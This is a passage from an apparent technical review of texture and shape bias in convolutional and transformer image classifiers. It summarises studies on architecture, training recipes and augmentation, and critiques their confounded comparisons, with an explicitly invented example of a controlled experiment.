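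### Convolutional networks and transformers without texture or shape

Burgert and colleagues compared architectures more directly by applying their suppression test to 12 networks. The table gives the accuracy that each network kept when they smoothed away fine texture or shuffled the squares of a 6 × 6 grid, which disrupts local shape:

| | Without texture | Without local shape | Parameters (millions) |
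|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9% | 76.3% | |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 79.5% | 27.6% | 25.6 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7% | 61.8% | 25.6 |
| ConvNeXt | 91.0% | 60.6% | 28.6 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 92.5% | 64.7% | 28.6 |
| EfficientNet | 89.2% | 24.0% | 30.0 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 89.7% | 42.3% | 24.0 |
| MobileNetV3 | 76.1% | 21.7% | 5.4 |
| ConvMixer | 81.5% | 43.7% | 21.1 |
| ViT | 92.1% | 63.6% | 86.6 |
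| DeiT | 92.6% | 73.0% | 86.6 |
| Swin | 90.6% | 71.3% | 87.8 |
| CLIP's ViT | 94.9% | 75.8% | 86.6 |

The last four networks are transformers. They do well on both tests, but so do the two ConvNeXt networks, which are convolutional. EfficientNet and MobileNetV3, older designs meant to save computation, lose most of their accuracy without local shape. MobileNetV3 is small, but EfficientNet has slightly more parameters (learned numbers) than ConvNeXt, so size doesn't explain EfficientNet's result.

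The two versions of ResNet-50 differ only in training. The modern recipe, which uses a longer schedule and stronger changes to the training pictures, raised accuracy without local shape from 27.6% to 61.8%. That closes 95% of the gap to ViT, and the recipe also closes 57% of the gap for texture. The transformers ViT and DeiT have essentially the same design but different training, and DeiT keeps nine percentage points more of its accuracy without local shape.

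EfficientNet, MobileNetV3 and ConvMixer still depended heavily on local shape despite modern training. Burgert and colleagues suggest that architecture or limited capacity may explain this, but they acknowledge that nobody has yet systematically separated the effects of architecture and training on these results.

Some of the improvement may also come from training on similar pictures. Modern recipes often cut pieces out of training images or hide parts of them, which resembles the shuffling in the test. A network trained this way may classify damaged pictures accurately in general, whatever features it normally uses to recognise an object.

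High accuracy on shuffled images may indicate that a network is more prone to false positives. Shuffling leaves texture largely intact, so a network could stay accurate by relying on texture. Burgert and colleagues saw signs of this when they trained ResNet-50 from scratch on smaller datasets, most clearly on a flower dataset. These networks were more sensitive to the loss of texture and colour than networks pretrained on ImageNet, yet several did better on heavily shuffled images.

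A network that can classify images without texture can still predict a class from texture alone. ConvNeXt keeps 91% of its accuracy without fine texture, but a larger ConvNeXt labelled at least 71% of the handwriting photographs in Spurious ImageNet "quill".

### Textures in transformers and in human judgement

de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues (2026), in *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models*, compared how networks represent textures, whatever names they give them. They used one convolutional network, VGG-19, and three transformers: CLIP's image network, DINOv2 and iGPT. From each of the 5,640 photographs in the Describable Textures Dataset, they generated three artificial versions:

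- a very simple pattern of black and white squares that matches one property of how neighbouring pixels in the photograph relate
- a greyscale texture that matches how strongly lines of various widths and directions occur together
- a detailed colour texture that matches VGG-19's Gram matrices for the photograph

They compared two sets of activations, A and B, by checking whether the same pictures are close to each other in both. Their measure is the information imbalance:

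Δ(A→B) = (2/N²) Σᵢ r(i)

N is the number of pictures, and r(i) is the rank, among picture i's neighbours in B, of the picture closest to i in A. If the closest picture in A is always the closest in B too, Δ is almost 0. If its rank in B is random, the average rank is about N/2 and Δ is about 1. With 5,640 pictures and an average rank of 564, Δ would be 0.2. De Paolis and colleagues averaged Δ for both directions and subtracted the result from 1, so a higher number means greater similarity.

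The three transformers were similar to each other on every kind of texture. VGG-19 was much less similar to them on artificial textures, but its similarity to them was about 0.5 on the texture photographs and 0.75 on photographs of objects. The transformers also arranged the photographs, the greyscale versions and the detailed versions in much the same way. CLIP scored at least 0.9 for every pair of these three, while VGG-19 scored at most about 0.1 for any pair of versions.

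To compare the networks with human perception, de Paolis and colleagues showed 51 people three textures for a fifth of a second and asked them to pick the odd one out. Two were of the same version and one was of another, such as two photographs and one greyscale texture. For each pair of versions, the researchers compared how hard people found it to tell them apart with how similar they were in each network. The correlation was 0.96 for CLIP and DINOv2, 0.94 for iGPT and 0.66 for VGG-19.

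They conclude that transformers match human texture perception better and that architecture may be the main reason. But each correlation is based on only six points, one for each pair of the four versions. The 95% confidence interval for VGG-19's correlation is roughly −0.3 to 0.96, which is too wide to show whether VGG-19 matches human judgement.

VGG-19's low similarity between versions is also surprising, since the detailed textures copy its own Gram matrices. This may be because the researchers prepared the activations differently. They describe averaging over all image positions for the transformers but mention no such step for VGG-19. If VGG-19's activations kept their positions, a copy with the same pattern in different places would look unrelated to the original.

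Because the networks differ in training task, data and size, comparing them cannot isolate the effect of attention. VGG-19 was the only convolutional network of the four and the only one trained to assign ImageNet labels. iGPT has nearly ten times as many parameters as VGG-19. De Paolis and colleagues state that all four networks were trained on ImageNet, but CLIP was trained on a separate collection of captioned images. The comparison also doesn't show whether any of the networks misclassifies a fence as a net.

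### Why a neuron is a poor unit for comparing architectures

Comparing single neurons across architectures is harder still, because individual neurons in transformers are difficult to interpret. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) tested this by using a sparse autoencoder to split each layer's activity into features. The researchers and 16 participants from outside the field rated samples of neurons and features without knowing which was which, and both groups found the features easier to interpret in every layer.

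The features also explained the class scores better. When the researchers kept only the most important units in each layer of a ViT, features scored 94% on a measure of how much of the original class score remained, compared with 61% for neurons. For CLIP, features scored 82% and neurons 32%. A transformer with fewer clear mesh neurons than ResNet-50 may therefore respond to mesh just as strongly, with its response spread over many neurons.

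Texture responses in a transformer may also depend on where the pattern lies relative to the boundaries between image patches. One early feature in the ViT responds to L-shaped corners, but only when a corner fits within a single patch. If early mesh responses work the same way, moving a fence by a few pixels could change them. A convolutional filter depends less on these boundaries.

The ViT nevertheless shared at least one association with the convolutional networks described earlier. In a picture of the class "freight car", a feature for graffiti contributed to the class score alongside features for containers and wheels. Finding this association in a transformer too suggests that it comes from ImageNet's photographs and not from convolution. For seven classes with known spurious features, the researchers switched off the feature responsible. This raised the network's AUC for telling pictures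 of the real object from pictures with only the spurious feature from 0.854 to 0.904, and lowered its ImageNet accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. SpuFix, the correction that works on combinations of neurons, reached an AUC of 0.917.

### Changing the training pictures, the task and the architecture

*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) provides the most controlled evidence on what causes texture bias in networks. Hermann and colleagues first trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 directly on images with conflicting shapes and textures, such as a large letter made of small copies of another letter. Both networks learned to identify the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones. This showed that convolutional networks can learn shape, so the researchers looked for what in ordinary ImageNet training favours texture.

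One cause is random cropping, a standard form of data augmentation (altering training pictures to make them more varied). The usual method keeps a random piece covering 8% to 100% of the picture and enlarges it to full size. A small crop often loses the object's outline but keeps its fur or mesh. When the researchers used crops from the centre instead, shape bias on cue-conflict images rose from 19.5% to 28.4% in ResNet-50, and it also rose in the three other networks they tested.

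They then added other changes to ResNet-50's training one after another. Each row below includes the changes above it:

| Training | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with random crops | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
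| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Changes applied more often | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Three times as much training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The share of texture answers fell by more than half without any change to the architecture, but accuracy on ordinary photographs also fell by 5.5 percentage points. This share matters more for false positives than the shape bias does, because it measures how often a texture determined the answer.

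The training task had a smaller effect. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on tasks that need no labels, then fitted a new last layer to name objects. The shape bias was 32.3% when the network had learned to tell how far a picture had been rotated, 14.4% when it had learned to match altered copies of the same picture, and 21.9% after ordinary training with labels. SimCLR, which also matches altered copies, gave 37.0%, but training with labels and SimCLR's augmentation gave 40.4%, so augmentation seems to explain most of SimCLR's advantage.

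Architecture also had a modest effect. Sixteen convolutional networks trained with the same settings had shape biases of roughly 20% to 30%. The more accurate networks gave more shape answers but not significantly fewer texture answers. Replacing every convolution in a ResNet-50 with attention lowered the shape bias only from 23.2% to 20.2%. That attention covered small neighbourhoods, so the result may not apply to a ViT, which can combine distant parts of a picture from the first layer.

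Networks can also differ in what their neurons encode in ways that their outputs don't show. Hermann and colleagues fitted simple classifiers to the last convolutional layers of AlexNet and ResNet-50. The classifiers using AlexNet's activations correctly identified the shape of a cue-conflict image 77.9% of the time and its texture 65.6% of the time. For ResNet-50, the figures were 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture. Shape became harder to recover from ResNet-50 after global average pooling.

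Newer results mostly support the view that training matters a great deal. Burgert and colleagues found similar evidence in two versions of ResNet-50, although their test measures what a network needs rather than what it is biased toward. De Paolis and colleagues are the main exception, as they attribute the differences they found to architecture. Their evidence is weaker on this point because they compared four networks that differ in several ways at once, whereas Hermann and colleagues changed one factor at a time.

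A network's reliance on texture also depends on what its training images show. Burgert and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 architecture, with the same basic augmentation, on photographs of everyday objects, on medical images and on aerial and satellite images. Networks trained on everyday photographs depended most on local shape, and those trained on medical images relied more on colour. Smoothing away texture hurt the networks trained on aerial images most, probably because farmland and housing look like textures from above.

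A modest change to the training data can alter a texture response. One of Kondapaneni and colleagues' bird networks had a concept that responded loosely to sandy textures. The regression could not reproduce this concept from the neurons of a second ResNet-18, which was trained on the same bird photographs plus photographs of cars.

### What comparisons of downloaded networks leave open

Researchers often download trained networks because training one on ImageNet takes a lot of computing. Downloading makes it easy to compare many networks, but they usually differ in several ways at once. In Burgert and colleagues' comparison, the transformers have about three times as many parameters as ResNet-50. CLIP was also trained on far more images, with captions instead of class labels.

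Kondapaneni and colleagues found that ViT-S, a small transformer, had a concept for mixed fruit that ResNet-50 could not reproduce. They describe both networks as trained on ImageNet, but the ViT-S filename indicates that the model was first trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection with many more classes. The extra images could explain the fruit concept just as well as the transformer's attention mechanism could.

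Kim and colleagues measured how well networks can use texture and shape alone. They compared networks only within each family, because the convolutional networks had trained with random crops only, while the transformers had also trained with augmentation that mixes pictures. Among the transformers, sensitivity to texture still ranged from 0.61 for CMT-S, which combines attention with convolution, to 0.75 for two versions of Swin.

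Suppose researchers trained two architectures with two recipes each, then tested them on 1,000 photographs of mesh with no volleyball in them. These invented numbers are the false "volleyball" labels:

| | Old recipe | New recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 80 | 30 |
| Transformer | 70 | 25 |

An old convolutional network produces 80 false labels, and a new transformer produces 25. When the training recipe is held constant, switching from convolution to attention accounts for only 5 or 10 of that difference of 55, and the recipe accounts for the other 45 or 50.

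A real version of this experiment would need several copies of each network, trained from different random starts, because a difference of five labels could otherwise be due to chance. The experiment would also need the same photographs with the mesh edited out, because a more accurate network makes fewer mistakes of every kind. If the new recipe reduced false "volleyball" labels equally with and without the mesh, it would have made the network better in general without making it less likely to mistake a fence for a net.
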